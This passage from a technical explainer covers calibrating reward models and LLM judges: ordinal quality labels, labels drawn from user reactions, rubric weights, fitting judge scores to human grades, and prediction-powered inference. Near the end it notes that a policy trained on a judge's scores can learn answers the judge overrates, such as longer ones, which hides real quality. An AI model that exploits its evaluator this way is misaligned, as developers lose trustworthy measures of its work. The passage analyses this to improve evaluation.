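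A second kind of label ties the ratings to absolute quality. Annotators mark responses as bad, normal or good, and training concentrates the probability on ratings 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 to match, so two good responses to the same prompt can no longer both be rated near 4.

To test whether the ratings worked as grades, experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. OPRM trained only on preferences generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Training with the extra labels moved scores for the good responses towards 7–9 and scores for the bad ones towards 1–3. On RewardBench, the researchers measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When calculated with the three quality levels, the error was 10.6 percent for the model trained only on preferences and 5.2 percent for the one trained with the extra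 labels.

These results are encouraging but limited. The set of 200 contained no middling responses, but a filter's hardest decisions are just above and below the threshold, where a model could be unreliable even if it separated excellent from terrible answers perfectly. The quality labels for general data also came partly from AI, with simple manual correction. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests that errors in those labels explain why the extra training improved some ranking benchmarks and lowered results on others.

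In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for absolute labels in ordinary chatbot conversations. A user may reject an answer, correct it, follow it up with interest or express satisfaction. They used a language model to classify these reactions into levels from 1 to 4 and discarded the unclear ones. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent contained no clear feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. After further searching for implicit approval, they had about 186,000 labelled answers.

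The reward model learns to predict the probability that the reaction will exceed each of the first three levels, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 2.85. Peng and colleagues chose this training loss because it does not assume equal steps between levels, but the final score does, because it is an average of the numbers 1 to 4, weighted by their probabilities.

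The test of whether scores are comparable across prompts used 948 answers from other conversations. It measured the chance that a random answer with a positive reaction would score higher than a random answer with a negative one, even if their prompts differed. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on preference pairs.

The test favoured WildReward, because the labels came from nearly the same process as its training data, while the other models were trained on different data. A fairer test of the method would train a Bradley–Terry model on pairs from the same conversations. Some requests may also draw complaints regardless of the answer, so a model could do better than chance using only the request. That would be acceptable for predicting satisfaction, but it would make the score misleading as a grade of the answer.

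User reactions are also an imperfect standard, because people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the data. With the corrections, the smaller of their two models preferred a justified refusal 90 percent of the time, up from 29 percent without them.

WildReward was also used successfully to train a policy. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with DPO on pairs of its own latest answers. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when WildReward was used to choose the pairs, and to 60.4 when ArmoRM was used. DPO uses only which answer in a pair is preferred, so this experiment did not test the absolute scores.

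### Written criteria

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with several questions that a person can inspect. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) generates such questions automatically for images. A vision-language model takes pairs of images that people have judged and generates criteria that could explain their choices. The method then scores each image on each criterion by the probability that the model answers "yes", and fits the weights that best predict the human preferences. Criteria that add little get a weight of zero. The procedure repeats with new criteria based on the pairs it still ranks wrongly.

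Suppose two criteria have weights of 2 and 1. An image with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 2.2 out of a possible 3, and another with 0.5 and 0.8 scores 1.8. The first has a predicted 60 percent chance of beating the second. A developer can see that the first image is stronger on the more important criterion and weak on the other, which a single reward score would not show.

The total is still untested as a grade. Kao and colleagues evaluated the method by its accuracy on preference pairs and by the quality of the generators it trained. They report improvements in both, but neither test shows whether 2.2 out of 3 means the same on different prompts. They also fit the weights to only 256 preference pairs, which give no evidence about a criterion that both images always satisfy equally well, even if failing it would ruin an image. A "yes" probability has no natural pass mark either,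 as Chen and colleagues found with VQAScore.

### Fitting scores to human grades

The most direct outside standard is a sample of human grades. A developer grades some responses and fits a rule that converts the model's scores into grades.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human grades and still need conversion. For example, a judge that scores every response exactly one grade too high correlates perfectly with human graders but never agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human grades, but only 27 of those also passed a test of agreement.

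The simplest method fits a line or curve that converts a raw score to an expected human grade. This makes the grades right on average, but it can't add information that the scores lack. Suppose human grades average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the raw scores have a correlation of 0.3 with them. A response whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected grade of 3 + 0.3z, so a response two standard deviations above average gets only 3.6. A grade of 4 requires a score 3.3 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 2,300 responses if the scores are normally distributed. A filter that accepts only grades of 4 or higher would therefore discard nearly everything, even though people would give about 16 percent of the responses a 4 or better.

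*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) avoids this crowding around the average by matching the whole distribution of scores. If people give a 5 to the top 10 percent of responses, the method also gives a 5 to the judge's top 10 percent. The resulting grades can match the human distribution even when individual grades are wrong, because even a judge that assigned scores at random could match it perfectly.

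Other conversions model why LLM judges and people disagree. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) assumes that both respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge's score also depends on features such as the length or tone of the response. The developer estimates the effects of these features from a small set of human labels and subtracts them. This brought the scores of six LLM judges closer to human judgments. The correction can also change the order of two responses to the same prompt if they differ in a feature such as length, which an increasing curve cannot do. It can correct only for features that the developer includes.

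Two human graders can also agree about a response's quality but place the boundary between a 3 and a 4 differently. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) trains a small network to predict human ratings from an LLM's answers to a rubric, and discusses estimating the quality behind each rating. That quality again has no fixed unit, because doubling a judge's predicted averages, spreads and boundaries leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Comparing judges therefore requires a further convention.

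### Correcting an average

Sometimes a developer only needs the average grade of a policy's responses. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many automatic scores with a small random sample of human labels. The estimate is

mean score of all responses + mean of (human grade − score) in the labelled sample.

Suppose an LLM judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. People grade 200 of them, chosen at random, and give an average of 3.0, while the judge's average for those 200 is 3.5. The judge overrates the sample by 0.5, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9. This is lower than the human average of 3.0 because the judge's scores suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest.

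The gain in precision depends on the judge. If human grades have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's scores have one of 0.8, and their correlation is 0.7, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.72. The standard error of the estimate is then

√(0.8²/10,000 + 0.72²/200) = 0.05,

compared with 0.07 for the 200 human grades alone. A developer would need about 375 human grades to do as well without the judge. With a correlation of 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.08, so it would be better to ignore the judge. Later versions of the method avoid this loss by giving weaker judges less weight.

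Correcting the average does not make individual grades reliable. Subtracting 0.5 from an answer's score of 4 gives 3.5, but the difference between the judge's grade and the human's still has a standard deviation of 0.72. If these errors are roughly normal and equally large at every score, the human grade could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.9. Grading 20,000 answers instead of 200 would make the average far more precise, because errors cancel in an average, but it would not narrow this range for a single answer.

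*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a model of LLM judges that compare two candidates, A and B. In the simplest case, the log-odds that judge j assigns to candidate A on item i are

aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where qᵢ is the preference that the panel of judges shares, aⱼ is how strongly this judge responds to it, bⱼ is a constant tendency to favour A, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error on that item. Suppose aⱼ is 1, the shared preference is 0.3 and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1. Even after a perfect correction for bⱼ, the judge will favour the wrong candidate 38 percent of the time.

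Removing ε as well would not guarantee a correct answer. If every judge on the panel prefers longer responses, that bias becomes part of the shared preference. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses correct answers to evaluate its model but not to fit it, so the fitting step cannot separate such a bias from quality.

### New prompts and new policies

A calibration fitted to responses from one mix of prompts can be wrong for another. Suppose a judge overrates cooking answers by 0.5 and underrates legal answers by 0.5. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the average needs no correction. If cooking later makes up 80 percent of the requests, the judge will overrate answers by 0.3 on average. Correcting each topic separately would prevent this, but the same problem could arise between groups of prompts that nobody has thought to separate.

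Applying an old correction to a new policy is riskier if the policy was trained on the scores being calibrated, because it may have learned to produce answers that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge in the previous example overrated the old policy's answers by 0.5. After training, the policy's average score rises from 3.4 to 3.8, so subtracting 0.5 gives an estimate of 3.3, up from 2.9. But if the new answers are longer and the judge now overrates them by 0.9, their true average is still 2.9, and the old human labels can't be used to detect the added bias.

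To estimate the average grade of a new policy's answers, a developer can grade a fresh random sample of them. For a threshold, the developer needs fresh labels on answers that score close to it, because errors on excellent and terrible answers rarely change a decision. If people approve 90 of 100 new answers that score just above the threshold, the approval rate for such answers is probably between 84 and 96 percent. The developer then has a measured error rate for that group, but still can't tell from the scores which answers are bad.
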